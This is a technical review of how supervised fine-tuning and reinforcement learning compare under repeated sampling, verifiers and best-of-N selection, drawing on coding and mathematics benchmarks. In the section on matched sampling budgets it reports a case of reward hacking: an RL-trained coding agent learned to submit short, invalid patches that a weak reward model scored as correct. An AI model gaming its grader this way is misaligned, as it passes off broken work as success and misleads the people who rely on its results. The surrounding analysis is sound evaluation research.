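The formula assumes that attempts at a given task are independent. Iyengar proves the formula and a version for attempts from several models, but notes that duplicate or near-duplicate answers break this assumption and may bias the prediction, especially at large N.

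### Why the rarely solved tasks suffer most

When p is small, the limit a/s is roughly p × t/f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the system can therefore raise a small success rate by a factor of at most 4.5. If p = 0.01, pass@500 is 99.3%, but verified success can't exceed 4.3% because the verifier accepts far more wrong attempts than correct ones.

This matters for SFT against RL because the tasks with small p are the ones that let a model catch up as N grows. The same verifier (t = 0.9, f = 0.2) gives the following results on the invented 100-task benchmark, where RL model A improved on some tasks and lost nothing, and RL model B improved on the same tasks but lost the ability to solve 35 others:

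| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Verified success with 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0% | 69.9% | 50.1% |
| RL model A | 47.5% | 74.1% | 61.8% |
| RL model B | 40.5% | 45.0% | 43.9% |

Model A's lead over the SFT model grows from 4.2 points at pass@8 to nearly 12 with the imperfect verifier. Model B still trails the SFT model, but by 6 points instead of 25, and the crossover between them moves from three attempts to four. The SFT model loses the most because most of the tasks it solves have a per-attempt success rate of p = 0.2. At that rate, only 53% of the attempts the verifier accepts are correct, compared with 98% at p = 0.9.

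So a pass@N curve can exaggerate how far extra attempts close the gap in a deployed system.

### Submitting the top-scored attempt

Many systems don't accept or reject. They score every attempt and submit the one with the highest score. Let $R_b$ be the share of a model's attempts that score at level b or lower, and $q_b$ the share of attempts at exactly level b that are correct. If the system breaks ties at random, then

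$$\text{best@}N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) q_b$$

The bracket is the chance that the highest score among N attempts is exactly b. As N grows, the highest score is almost certain to be at the top level, so accuracy at lower levels stops mattering and the limit is the share of top-level attempts that are correct.

Choosing the top-scored attempt can work better or worse than accepting or rejecting each one. Suppose a verifier scores correct attempts high 50% of the time, middling 40% and low 10%, and wrong ones high 5%, middling 15% and low 80%. Accepting everything above "low" gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, as before. But with p = 0.3, the top-scored of eight attempts is correct 75.0% of the time, compared with 64.9% for accepting or rejecting, and the limit for many attempts rises to 81.1%.

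Now suppose that the 20% of wrong attempts that fool the verifier all score high. The values of t and f haven't changed, but best@N peaks at 53.9% with six attempts and then falls towards 51.7%. Attempts beyond the sixth lower it because each one is another chance to draw a wrong answer that scores high.

Selectors can help or hurt in practice. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that submitting the attempt scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, succeeded 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method succeeded only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that verifiers for coding agents trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could do worse as the number of candidates grew.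 They attribute this to occasional wrong attempts that received very high scores.

### False positives as a cap on resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already argued that selection limits best-of-N. It responded to the hope that weak models could match strong ones by retrying until an answer passed a check. The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems that each have an original test suite and a much more thorough one. The original tests served as the verifier, and the thorough tests determined which answers were correct.

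Weaker models' passing solutions were more often wrong. For some models, the share of passing solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. Such a model can't catch up with GPT-4o at any budget, for the same reason as in the f = 0.2 case in the table above.

Stroebl and colleagues also charged a price for submitting wrong code. With a price of c for a wrong submission, a value of 1 for a correct one and 0 for submitting nothing, the expected reward on one task is

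$$\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]\left[\frac{a}{s} - c\left(1-\frac{a}{s}\right)\right]$$

The second bracket doesn't depend on N, so on a single task more attempts either always help or always hurt. In the running example they hurt once c is above about 1.9. A benchmark contains both kinds of task. Acceptances from the first few attempts are mostly on easy tasks and usually right, while those from later attempts are on hard tasks and more often wrong. The best N in their experiments was therefore finite even when computing was free, often below 10 and sometimes zero.

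Their experiment compared models of different strengths, not SFT with RL, and much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. They also left open what happens when a model writes the tests, which is common for coding agents. The cap doesn't depend on those details and applies whenever wrong attempts get past the selector.

### The follow-up of October 2026

Iyengar used this cap to build a planning method called SPLIT. It estimates p, t and f across tasks from a small set of labelled attempts, then predicts how many attempts to make and how strict the verifier should be.

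The starkest example involves no trained verifier. On the 128 MATH problems, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@N climbs to 98% with thousands of samples, a majority vote among the same samples stayed near 43%. Voting can find the right answer only where it is also the most common one, and on many of these problems the model gets it right once in hundreds of tries. (For coding agents a vote is harder to set up at all, since two correct patches are rarely identical.)

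In the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a 32-billion-parameter SFT agent from the R2E-Gym project made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues, and a second model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt, the agent solved 32.5% of issues. Rejecting every patch that the second model rated below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, so the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. SPLIT selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the top-scored patch beat every fixed threshold.

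A strict filter lowers a model's score when it gets one attempt but can raise it when it gets sixteen. If a comparison uses the same threshold for both sides, a score for "one attempt plus verifier" may therefore understate what the model can do alone.

Extra judging doesn't reliably fix a poor verifier. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final score barely changed. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine calls raised the score by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

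Iyengar also measured f separately for 17 models on HumanEval. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which was about the share of passing answers that are wrong rather than the share of wrong answers that pass. A strong model's wrong answers may pass more often, but it produces far fewer of them, so its accepted answers can still be more accurate. If the tests pass every correct answer, a strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 produces accepted answers that are 97% correct, compared with 69% for a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.05.

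### The same agent with a different verifier

A selector's contribution is clearest when only the selector changes and the agent and N stay fixed. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent with SFT and then with RL. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 52.0% of issues in one attempt after SFT and 55.0% after RL. They then had several verifiers choose among eight attempts by the RL model. The agent solved 59.4% and 59.6% of issues with two verifiers from earlier projects, and 68.2% with the team's own verifier.

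According to the paper's appendix, the verifier used to get 68.2% has the human developers' fix and the benchmark's hidden tests in its prompt, and it predicts whether the agent's patch would pass. A user with a new bug has neither, so the figure to compare with other systems' best@8 is about 59.5%.

Even with the answers in its prompt, this verifier was only 75% accurate on held-out attempts. Its published precision and recall imply that it passed roughly a quarter of the wrong patches. Changing the verifier moved the score by almost nine points, about three times the gain from RL with a single attempt.

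Shum and colleagues compared five verifiers on the same 32 attempts per issue. With one attempt per issue, the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified. When a verifier chose from the 32 attempts, the agent solved between 51.2% and 62.0%, depending on the verifier. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% with one attempt and between 65.0% and 74.6% with a verifier choosing from 32. Max scored lower with three of the five verifiers than with a single attempt. The weaker verifiers included two from DeepSWE, an RL-trained agent whose own published score also depends heavily on N. SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues trained themselves, gave the highest score for both agents.

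The results of Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, show how a choice of verifier can change the distance between two models. They trained SFT agents of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, sampled 32 attempts per issue, and ran four public verifiers on each agent's attempts. These are the two smaller agents on SWE-bench Verified:

| Score | 7B agent | 14B agent | Gap (points) |
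|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50.0% | 57.4% | 7.4 |
| pass@32 | 76.0% | 78.4% | 2.4 |
| best@32, OpenHands verifier | 52.9% | 62.0% | 9.1 |
| best@32, R2E-Gym verifier | 55.9% | 62.6% | 6.7 |
| best@32, SWE-Lego 8B verifier | 57.9% | 60.6% | 2.7 |
| best@32, SWE-Lego 30B verifier | 57.9% | 61.0% | 3.1 |

Within each best@32 row, both agents use 32 samples and the same verifier, yet the gap between them ranges from 2.7 to 9.1 points across rows. The SWE-Lego 8B verifier is tied for best on the 7B agent but is the worst on the 14B agent. One point is only five issues, so the two-point spread for the 14B agent could be chance. The five-point spread for the 7B agent is less likely to be chance.

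All four verifiers also fell far short of the pass@32 ceiling. The best closed about 30% of the gap between pass@1 and pass@32 for the 7B agent and about 23% for the 32B agent.

### Matched N doesn't make a selector neutral

A selector can have a different t and f for each model, so a comparison may be unfair even when both models get the same N and the same selector. Suppose an SFT model has p = 0.3 and an RL model has p = 0.4. The verifier accepts 10% of the SFT model's wrong attempts and 30% of the RL model's, with t = 0.9 for both. The RL model leads at pass@1 (40% to 30%) and at pass@8 (98.3% to 94.2%). When the verifier chooses among eight attempts from each model, the SFT model leads by 76.6% to 66.5%.

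Training the verifier on one model's mistakes can produce such a difference. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. It beat the next-best verifier by 7.4 points on Flash and 7.0 on Max, but by only 4.2 on OpenHands-LM-32B, which supplied none of its training data. This pattern would be expected if SWE-RM worked better on the models it was trained on, but OpenHands-LM is also a weaker agent, so there may have been less to gain.

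In a more direct test, a verifier trained on the agent's own attempts scored only 0.4 points higher than one trained on Claude's, or two issues out of 500, for both Flash and Max. So a verifier can transfer well between coding agents, at least when they run in similar software. Poor transfer is probably a greater risk for verifiers trained on narrower data.

A selector can also distort the comparison when the same verifier supplied the reward during RL. RL makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including wrong attempts that score highly. Sun and colleagues saw an extreme case when they used a weaker reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent was submitting short, invalid patches that the reward model marked as correct. That model would have been a hopeless selector for this agent, but might have worked tolerably for the SFT model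 it started from. Their main run used a better reward model and did not collapse this way. The same model also selected the answers for the 68.2% score, so it is a poor tool for comparing the agent before and after RL, even leaving aside the hidden tests.

A verifier with a short context would also put whichever model writes longer attempts at a disadvantage, even if those attempts are correct. When Shum and colleagues limited their verifier to 32,000 tokens of context, it could score only 12.5% of attempts, and best-of-32 selection solved 67.4% of issues. With 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and the result rose to 74.4%.

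Some of this bias is fixable. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker Llama model using 19 reward models with one fixed threshold. For 16 of the 19, more of the stronger model's wrong answers passed. When he set a separate threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of 19, which is what chance would give. Submitting the top-scored attempt avoids the threshold problem, since raising all of one model's scores by the same amount doesn't change which attempt comes first. This doesn't help if the verifier gives unusually high scores to one model's wrong answers. To detect that, an evaluator has to label a sample of each model's attempts and measure t and f for both.

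## Experiments that train SFT and RL models from the same starting model

The fairest way to compare SFT with RL is to train both models from the same starting model and test them with the same prompts, token limit and temperature. A gap between them can't come from a difference in size or pre-training. On each task, both models also start with the same success rate p, so an evaluator can see which tasks each method helped or hurt.

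Starting SFT and RL from the same model does not control for every difference between them. SFT trains on worked solutions that contain some of the teacher's knowledge, while an RL model has to find solutions itself. The two methods also use different numbers of updates, and there is no accepted way to convert one kind of update into the other. RL may outperform a short SFT run on poor examples, but that result would be weak evidence about SFT in general.

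Researchers also often run RL on a model that has already had SFT. Comparing the models before and after RL then shows what RL adds to SFT, not which method works better alone.

Most published pass@N plots compare a trained model with its starting model to see whether training lowered pass@N at large N. Such a plot can show an RL model falling behind its starting model, but it doesn't show how an SFT model would have done.

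### Four RL runs and one SFT run

Yang trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model. Four of them used GRPO, a common RL algorithm that has the model make a group of G attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the group's average. Yang used groups of 4, 8 and 16, and repeated the G = 4 run with a KL penalty one-tenth as strong. Each run made 100 updates, using 128 problems per update from a pool of 8,000.

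The fifth model was trained with SFT on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with reference solutions, for three epochs (132 updates).

The SFT and RL models received similar numbers of updates but different amounts of training material. The SFT model was trained on 4,215 solutions, counting repeats, while the RL models generated about 51,000 (G = 4) to 205,000 (G = 16) attempts.

In a first test, with 256 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, all four RL models dropped slightly below the starting model beyond about N = 128. Yang calculated that a test of this size had at most a 7% chance of confirming so small a loss, so the result was inconclusive.

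The main test therefore used 3,000 new problems, half from the corpus that supplied the training pool and half from the MATH test set. All six models, including the starting model, made 256 attempts at each problem. Yang then selected the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer, and had each model make 4,096 new attempts at each one, about 17 million in total. For N above 256, Yang counted the other 2,300 problems as solved, which adds less than 0.002 points of error.

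At N = 1 the RL model with G = 8 beat the starting model by about 23 points, and the SFT model beat it by about 12. Both leads shrank quickly as N grew. By a few hundred attempts the RL models had lost theirs:

| Model | First N at which it trails the starting model | Problems ahead or behind at N = 4,096 (of 3,000) | 95% band at N = 4,096, in points | SFT model's lead over it at N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
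| RL, G = 4 | 214 | −10 | −1.0 to +0.3 | 34 problems |
| RL, G = 8 | 178 | −17 | −1.2 to +0.1 | 41 problems |
| RL, G = 16 | 234 | −16 | −1.2 to +0.1 | 40 problems |
| RL, G = 4, weaker penalty | 216 | −14 | −1.1 to +0.2 | 38 problems |
| SFT | never | +24 | +0.2 to +1.4 | – |

The bands come from a paired test that covers the whole curve at once, and they are wide compared with the RL losses. Only the G = 8 model has a crossover confirmed by its band, which first lies entirely below zero at N = 791 and includes zero again by N = 4,096. The evidence that SFT stayed ahead of the starting model is firmer, because the band for that comparison stays above zero at every N up to 4,096.

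The last column is calculated by subtraction because Yang tested each model only against the starting model. The SFT model leads the four RL models by 1.1 to 1.4 points at N = 4,096. For three of the four, the RL model's 95% confidence band lies entirely below the SFT model's. Both bands in each pair hold with at least 90% confidence, so the SFT lead over those three is probably real. For the G = 4 model with the normal penalty, the bands overlap slightly.

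The same subtraction gives RL (G = 8) a lead of about 11 points over SFT at N = 1. At N = 178, the G = 8 model has just dropped below the starting model while the SFT model is still above it, so SFT must have overtaken RL before RL fell behind the starting model. Using a plot of only the RL model and its starting model to choose between SFT and RL would therefore put the crossover at too large an N.

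RL's advantage on one attempt is eight to ten times as large as SFT's advantage on 4,096 attempts. That SFT advantage also comes from problems that the models solve very rarely, where an imperfect selector loses the most accuracy. SFT's advantage would therefore be useful mainly where checking is close to perfect, as with a formal proof.

Yang cut off every answer at 3,072 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. On a related set of 1,000 problems, the starting model hit that limit on 12.8% of its attempts. Some of the trained models' gains, including those from SFT, may come just from learning to finish within the limit.

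The runs were also short, and the model was small, at 1.5 billion parameters. Yang notes that well-known public RL models were trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps. The experiment is good evidence that RL can do worse than SFT at large N when both start from the same model, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

### Where 256 attempts stop being informative

Before drawing all 4,096 attempts, Yang used the first 256 to predict the results. The predictions were accurate near N = 256. The four predicted RL crossovers were at N = 202, 196, 196 and 321, and the observed crossovers were at 214, 178, 234 and 216, respectively.

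Two predictions at N = 4,096 got the direction wrong. One put the G = 4 model 1.2 points ahead of the starting model, but it was 0.3 points behind. The other put the SFT model 0.3 points behind the starting model, but it was 0.8 points ahead. The fitted curves also had SFT falling below the starting model at N = 2,875, which never happened. The error ranges at N = 4,096 were about six points wide, roughly ten times the size of the predicted effects.

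This matters for comparing SFT with RL because the fitted curves ranked the methods wrongly. Their predictions at N = 4,096 placed the G = 4 RL model above the SFT model.

### What each method does to variety

Yang also counted how many different final answers each model gave in 256 attempts at a problem. The starting model averaged 18.2 and gave its most common answer in 51% of attempts. After RL, the average fell to 4.0–4.4, and the most common answer made up 83–85% of attempts. After SFT, the average was 8.6, and the most common answer made up 69% of attempts.

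SFT also narrowed the range of answers by more than half, though less than RL did. On some problems it moved probability towards a rare correct answer that RL dropped. One problem asked for the bound that Chebyshev's inequality guarantees. The starting model gave the right bound once in 256 attempts and more often gave an answer that assumed a normal distribution, which the problem did not justify. After SFT the model was right 39 times in 256. The four RL models never gave the right bound, and each gave the normal-distribution answer more than 80% of the time.

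Yang's explanation is that RL strengthens the model's most common wrong answer when a group of attempts contains no correct one. With p = 1/256, 98% of groups of 4 and 94% of groups of 16 contain no correct attempt, which may be why quadrupling the group size made so little difference. But the model gets no direct training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. Training also didn't include the 3,000 test problems, so the drift on them presumably comes from updates on other problems, which affect them because the same network handles all the problems.

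RL also had less even effects than SFT. Among problems with the same starting success rate, the rates after training had a standard deviation of about 0.25 for the RL models and 0.18 for the SFT model. Uneven effects lower pass@N at every N above 1, for the same reason that a wider spread of p does. (A small group of problems that RL stops solving altogether accounts for the late losses.)

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) measured variety in the written solutions instead of the final answers. They drew 256 attempts per problem on three sets of competition problems, grouped attempts with similar text, and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect attempts. RL sharply reduced the number of incorrect groups and also reduced the number of correct ones. SFT increased the number of correct groups but left many incorrect ones. The pattern held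 for models of several sizes and on HumanEval's programming problems.

These were public models that different teams had trained from the same base model, with different data and budgets. The SFT models had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, which is probably why SFT could add new solutions here. A set of 1,405 reference solutions is a much smaller supply of examples to learn from.

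SFT may produce more groups of correct solutions partly because it raises the success rate, which leaves more correct attempts to sort into groups. The drop under RL is harder to explain by success rate, because RL raised the success rate and still left fewer correct groups. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that this drop is why starting models overtake RL models at large N. That inference is shaky because pass@N depends on how often the model solves a task, and a model that solves it the same way every time has a perfect score at every N. Having fewer kinds of correct solution would hurt only if some tasks needed the kinds that disappeared.

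They found a similar contrast in single sentences. They sorted the sentences from all the attempts into 2,000 clusters and measured how steeply use fell from the most common cluster to the rarest. RL made the fall about 2.5 times steeper and SFT reduced its steepness to about a third, so RL models reuse a smaller set of steps.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 640 attempts per problem, but on only 60 problems, from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an SFT model trained from it on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and an RL model trained from that SFT model. SFT raised pass@N substantially. RL did not raise it further, though RL is known to raise pass@1, and it reduced the variety of answers much more than SFT had.

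They also compared which problems each model failed on all 640 attempts. No model's failures included all of another's, so each round of training led the model to solve some problems it had failed before and fail others it had solved. The RL model failed on more problems than the SFT model it came from. With 60 problems, each is worth 1.7 points, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

### How much the SFT examples matter

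An SFT model with one solution per problem and an SFT model with twenty can behave quite differently. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this by controlling everything from the beginning. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. From each copy they ran several kinds of training until it converged:

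- RL (GRPO) directly on the saved copy;
- SFT with one randomly chosen solution per problem;
- SFT with every available solution, about 23 per problem on average, which they call SFT-Gold;
- RL on top of each kind of SFT.

The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a large collection of mathematics problems with solutions, and the tests measured pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For copies pre-trained on at least 10 billion tokens, direct RL beat one-solution SFT at pass@1 and roughly equalled it at pass@8 and pass@32. SFT-Gold beat direct RL at both pass@8 and pass@32, and also beat one-solution SFT followed by RL. SFT-Gold followed by RL had the best pass@1.

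Varying only the number of solutions per problem therefore changed whether SFT beat RL at N = 32. Bansal and colleagues regard one solution as the realistic case, since getting 23 good ones usually takes a stronger model or expensive human work. That is fair for a new domain, but developers of coding agents routinely collect many successful trajectories from stronger models.

In their experiments, the effect of RL also depended on which model it started from. When RL followed one-solution SFT, pass@1 kept rising but pass@32 fell slightly. When RL ran directly on the pre-trained copy, both rose. They conclude that RL narrows a model only after SFT has taught it the solutions, and that RL on its own broadens it.

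Yang's results make this hard to accept in general. Yang's RL models also started from a model without SFT and were ahead of it at N = 32, but they fell behind it at around 200 attempts. A test that stops at 32 can't distinguish a model that has broadened from one that will fall behind later.

The study may also overstate RL's results for copies with little pre-training. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed to improve the model on some random seeds, and Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked. Direct RL did worse relative to SFT on the harder MATH problems. It caught up when they added 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the pre-training, but making the model four times larger did not increase the gain from RL. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, the model lost 4 to 8 points on average after both kinds of SFT and almost none after RL, which favours RL regardless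 of N.

### When SFT goes on too long

SFT can itself shrink the gain from extra attempts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions and compared checkpoints from the same run. (This is a different Liu from the one who proved the crossover bound.) They report pass@1 on MATH-500 and how much higher the score was with K attempts, so adding the two gives pass@K:

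| Checkpoint | Average token entropy | pass@1 | Gain from K attempts | pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 | 23.4% |
| After 2 epochs | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 | 30.5% |
| After 32 epochs | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 | 27.0% |

After 32 epochs, or passes through the training data, the model had practically memorised the examples. Its entropy, which measures how undecided it is about the next token, was close to zero. Its pass@1 was 0.6 points higher than at 2 epochs, but its pass@K was 3.5 points lower. This is the crossover usually seen with RL, but here SFT alone produced it. The contrast between broadening SFT and narrowing RL therefore reflects typical amounts of training rather than a fixed property of either method.

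The extra SFT also made later RL less effective. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the 32-epoch model scored higher than the 2-epoch model before RL (10.0% versus 9.1%) but lower after it (14.9% versus 17.0%). Liu and colleagues repaired much of the damage by averaging the overtrained weights with the original ones and resetting the small share of neurons most responsible for the overconfidence. The repaired model scored 5.4% before RL and 17.5% after.

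"The SFT model" in a comparison table could therefore be any of these checkpoints. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 will tend to get one that does worse with many attempts.

### SFT baselines with bugs

Software faults have weakened some published SFT baselines in work on hybrid methods. These methods mix SFT and RL in a single run and are usually reported to beat SFT followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues cite a warning by Limozin and colleagues (2026) that several hybrid methods were compared against SFT baselines whose scores were too low. A correctly implemented run of SFT followed by RL can match or beat these hybrid methods.

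A bug like this is hard to see from outside because the SFT run still finishes and gives a plausible score, though a lower one than it should. In a comparison at N = 1, the error inflates RL's apparent lead. The best protection is a second check on the SFT model, such as whether it reproduces a known result for the same data and starting model. If Yang's SFT run had such a bug, RL's true lead at N = 1 would probably be smaller than 11 points, and SFT's lead at large N might be bigger.

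### Agents

There is less evidence of this kind for agents, and most of it measures pass@1. In 2025 the cloud company Nebius trained a coding agent from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and measured its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. The starting model solved 11% of issues. Rejection fine-tuning on the agent's own successful attempts raised this to 20%, and subsequent RL raised it to 39%.

The SFT examples here came from the agent itself rather than a stronger teacher, so the experiment is a clean test of what RL adds when both stages learn from the same source. It provides little evidence about an SFT agent that has copied a much better one. Sun and colleagues' agent gained only three points from RL (52% to 55%), after SFT had already taken it much further. The two projects used different models and software, but it would be natural for RL to add less when SFT has done more.

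The pass@1 scores give a lower bound on how many attempts the rejection-tuned agent needs to match one attempt by the RL agent. For a given pass@1, pass@N is highest when every task has the same success probability p. With p = 0.2 on every task, two attempts give 36% and three give 49%, so the 20% agent needs at least three attempts to reach the RL agent's 39%, even with a perfect judge. By the same reasoning, the 11% starting model needs at least five. There is no upper bound, because the 20% agent might solve the same fifth of the issues every time. Narrowing the range requires scores at larger N.

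Liu and colleagues also ran their overtraining experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model acting as a customer-service agent that uses tools. After RL, the model with moderate SFT completed 78.3% of the retail tasks, compared with 70.3% for the model with excessive SFT. On the airline tasks, the model with moderate SFT did worse, completing 16.1% compared with 19.9%. Excessive SFT therefore clearly hurt results in mathematics, but its effect on agent tasks was mixed.

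There is one result for tool use at larger N, from Deng and colleagues, who compared models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter raised pass@N, but the models without RL still eventually equalled or passed the RL models as N grew. Running a calculation in the middle of a mathematics answer is much simpler than fixing a bug over dozens of turns, and Yang lists large-N crossovers in multi-turn agents as an open question.

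### Training RL for the best of N

If ordinary RL loses at large N because it trains for one attempt, an obvious remedy is to train for k attempts. On a task with success rate p, the change in pass@k from a small change in the model's weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Ordinary RL follows $\nabla_\theta\, p$. Training for pass@k follows the same direction on each task but multiplies it by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For k = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 at p = 0.01, 1.7 at p = 0.2, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and practically zero at p = 0.9. It falls below 1 at about p = 0.26. Training for pass@k therefore puts more weight on tasks that the model seldom solves.

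The training software doesn't know p, so it has to estimate the multiplier from the attempts in each group. Suppose a group has n attempts, of which c are correct. Each correct attempt can get the weight

$$k\,\binom{n-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

The fraction is the chance that k − 1 other attempts, picked at random from the group, are all wrong. An attempt therefore gets more credit the more likely it is to be the only success in a set of k. With n = 16 and k = 8, a single correct attempt gets a weight of 8. If four are correct, each gets about 1. If eight are correct, each gets about 0.01, and if ten or more are correct, each gets 0.

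Max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts, extends pass@k to graded rewards, such as the share of tests that a program passes. With pass-or-fail rewards, the two are the same. Bagirov and colleagues, whose ordinary RL run lowered pass@128, derived an RL update for max@k and report that it raises that score.

Training for pass@8 on its own keeps only some of the one-attempt gain. A task with a one-attempt success rate of p = 0.5 already has a pass@8 of 99.6%, so this training does almost nothing to raise p further, even though a user who runs the model once will see it fail half the time.

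The earlier example of two competing strategies shows the price. One strategy solves 50 tasks, the other solves the remaining 10, and the model starts by using each half the time:

| Share of attempts using the first strategy | Tasks solved with 1 attempt | Tasks solved with 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30.0 | 56.3 |
| 63% (best for pass@4) | 35.2 | 57.5 |
| 90% | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| 100% (best for pass@1) | 50.0 | 50.0 |

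Training for pass@4 improves both scores over the starting model, so it removes the crossover. However, it achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain on one attempt. When strategies compete like this, no choice of k maximizes both scores.

On real tasks the conflict may be milder, because RL can also improve how well a strategy works, not only how often the model uses it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* reports that training with a higher k solved more of the hard problems, and that changing k during the run improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Starting with a high k and lowering it later makes sense given the multiplier, since a high k helps the model improve on tasks it rarely solves and a low k then makes it solve them reliably.

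None of these objectives helps with a task when every attempt in the group fails, whatever k is. A worked solution is the most direct way to teach such a task, which is a reason to keep some SFT in training.

Bansal and colleagues combined RL and SFT by computing an update for each at every step, with separate optimisers, and applying the average. With one solution per problem, the combined method had the highest pass@32 of all their recipes, from every copy of the model they tested, and it preserved the model's scores outside mathematics. Its pass@1 was lower than that of both direct RL and SFT alone.

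Yang cautions that studies proposing fixes for the crossover have generally reported only average scores, or a separate error range at each N. Neither is enough to show that the crossover has gone, because the loss at large N may be only one or two points and the scores at neighbouring values of N come from the same attempts. Yang estimates that confirming a loss as small as the one in the G = 8 run would take about 32,000 problems, with 256 attempts per model on each.

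## Public RL-trained models re-tested against their starting models

Controlled training runs are mostly short and use small models, so evidence about larger models and longer RL runs comes from re-testing published models. Later re-tests have followed the method of Yue and colleagues (2025), who gave each RL-trained model and its starting model up to 1,024 attempts per problem and compared their pass@N curves.

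Whether such a pair can tell us anything about SFT depends on the starting model:

| Task | RL-trained model | Starting model | SFT before RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO models | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | No, these are base models |
| Code | Code-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Yes, instruction tuning |
| Code | DeepCoder-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes, on DeepSeek-R1's outputs |
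| Visual mathematics | The team's own GRPO run | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes, instruction tuning |

In mathematics, the study therefore compares RL-trained models with base models that had no fine-tuning. A base model catching up at large N is not direct evidence of how an SFT model would have done. The code and vision curves, however, compare SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

### The reversal at large N

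Yue and colleagues sampled both models at temperature 0.6, allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer in most tests, and gave both the same instructions with no worked examples. Base models often answer in the wrong format without examples, so this set-up probably widens the RL model's lead on a single attempt.

The RL models led with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, N, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead of its RL version at N = 128. The code and vision tests showed the same reversal, so it isn't limited to base models.

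The RL models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In one stretch of about 50 coding problems, the instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and Code-R1 solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones.

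They also checked whether the RL model's answers were improbable under the base model. For two AIME problems, they computed each answer's perplexity, which is low when the base model gives high probability to each successive token. The RL model's answers had about as low a perplexity as the base model's most typical answers. This is weak evidence because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens, so a long answer full of routine steps can have low perplexity even if its few decisive steps are very improbable.

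Their own RL runs show how much the result depends on the length of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition-mathematics set, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
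| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the RL model still beat its starting model on MATH-500 at N = 256 and was less than a point behind it on Omni-MATH. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Models trained with three of the study's five other RL algorithms matched or slightly beat the starting model at N = 256 on both test sets. So a claim that RL lowers pass@256 should include the number of training steps.

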